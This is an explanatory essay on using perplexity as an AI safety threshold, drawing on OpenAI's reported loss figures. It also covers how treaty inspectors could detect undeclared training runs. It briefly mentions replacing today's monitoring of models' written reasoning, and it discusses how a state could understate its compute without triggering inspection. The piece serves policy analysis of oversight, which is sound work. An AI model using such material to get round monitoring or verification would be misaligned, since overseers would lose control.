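Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.2. The model did as well as if it had chosen each token from about 2.2 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one.

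OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times. The table converts the published losses, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log loss | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Over 45% |
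| Model that began to answer open mathematical questions | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better monitor their models. One such improvement in monitoring would be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. He didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

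If an agreement limited a model's loss instead of its training compute, members would not need to estimate compute from the model's abilities. The limit would also account for better training methods, which a compute limit misses. But only the owner knows the loss of an unreleased model, so members would depend even more on access to it.

Unlike any test of public models, the chart includes a model that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than its public ones. But they can't convert the gap into benchmark points or compute, because nobody has established how a given fall in loss translates into either.

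That kind of conversion can mislead, because the chart shows similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki includes the problem in his own list of the measure's weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Reasoning step by step lets a model solve much harder problems without changing its loss.

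This is a serious flaw for pacing development, but it is partly an advantage for estimating pre-training compute. An owner can't improve the loss by letting the model run longer before it answers, so loss reflects pre-training compute more directly than a benchmark score does.

Even so, the similar losses would mean that GPT-5.2 took less than a twentieth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. This assumes that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of three each year, the lowest estimate in common use. Such a low figure is possible, since OpenAI may have wanted a small model that was cheap to run, but it is also a reason to suspect the measurements.

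According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the way OpenAI measured the losses may have produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A small set of one company's code might also favour models whose training data happened to resemble it.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could be part of the explanation. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one model's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other's cuts it into 900, its loss per token is 1.00. This difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer makes fewer tokens out of the same code,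 the later models would look worse than they are.

The problem is even greater between developers, because they also train on different data and test on different texts. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would correct for differences between tokenizers, but a developer that trains mostly on code would still do better on a test made of code. Mowshowitz thinks the figures would be useful even without comparisons between developers, because they show how fast each one is improving.

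Pachocki also points out that some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a minimum above zero, and that nobody knows what this minimum is. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss that a better model could still avoid, but if it is 0.3, the same fall removes only 17%. Converting loss into compute, or setting a limit near 0.7, would require knowing which figure is closer to the truth.

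All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and no outsider has published a check of them. Publishing them risked showing competitors where the company stands, but Pachocki decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. A state might decide otherwise, or publish figures from an older model. To avoid relying on the state's word, inspectors could run the measurement in a secure environment, on a text they had written. But as with any test, a poor result might only mean that the owner had submitted a worse model.

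### A surprising model as a reason to inspect

None of this helps with a model whose existence the state denies. Inspectors need the model itself to run a secure test or take a measurement, and evaluators see only the laboratories that let them in. A declared laboratory could honestly pass every inspection while the state runs a second one that it never declared.

A released model could then be a reason to ask for more access. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines a US-China agreement requiring both countries to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could request managed access, an inspection under rules that protect unrelated secrets. Daley doesn't mention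 a surprisingly strong model as such evidence, but it would fit, since it can justify questions even when it is too weak a basis for an accusation.

The secretariat would first have to rule out innocent explanations. It could ask the state to demonstrate a better training method in a small experiment, or to show that it had distilled a foreign model. If the answer was unconvincing, inspectors could check the model's training records and the chips at declared sites. If the model seems to have needed six times its declared compute, and the chips at every known site were busy with other work, the training must have happened somewhere else, and inspectors would have to look for missing chips.

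Daley's historical example shows how hard it can be to agree on the number of such inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites where no test had taken place, and each visit would also have been a chance to spy. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

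Outsiders who test AI models have a similar problem, since a model built with better methods can look like one built with hidden compute. To use invented numbers, suppose an honest state releases 20 models a year. If testers ask for an inspection whenever their best estimate of a model's compute exceeds the declared amount, they might flag a fifth of the models, or four a year. That is more than the Soviet offer of 1963 would have covered and fewer than the Americans wanted. If testers leave a wide margin for error and flag only 3%, they would raise about one false alarm every 20 months, but a state could then understate its compute by a large factor without triggering an inspection. Members would therefore have to choose the margin and the number of inspections together.

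According to Daley, each side's fears can make the other's worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about whether it complies, so its rivals ask for more access, which increases its fear of spying. Rivals could also use a good model as a pretext to look at the methods behind it. Daley therefore proposes that the two sides test in advance what each inspection method can detect and what secrets it exposes.

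A surprising model also appears late. Daley argues that an agreement that detects a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A public release comes even later, perhaps by years, so an inspection at that point could only prevent the next run. Daley would add checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access.

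If releasing a strong model triggers an inspection, even an honest state has a reason to release less. Members could limit this effect by inspecting some declared sites at random, whatever a state has released, and by letting every state explain a surprising result before inspectors visit.
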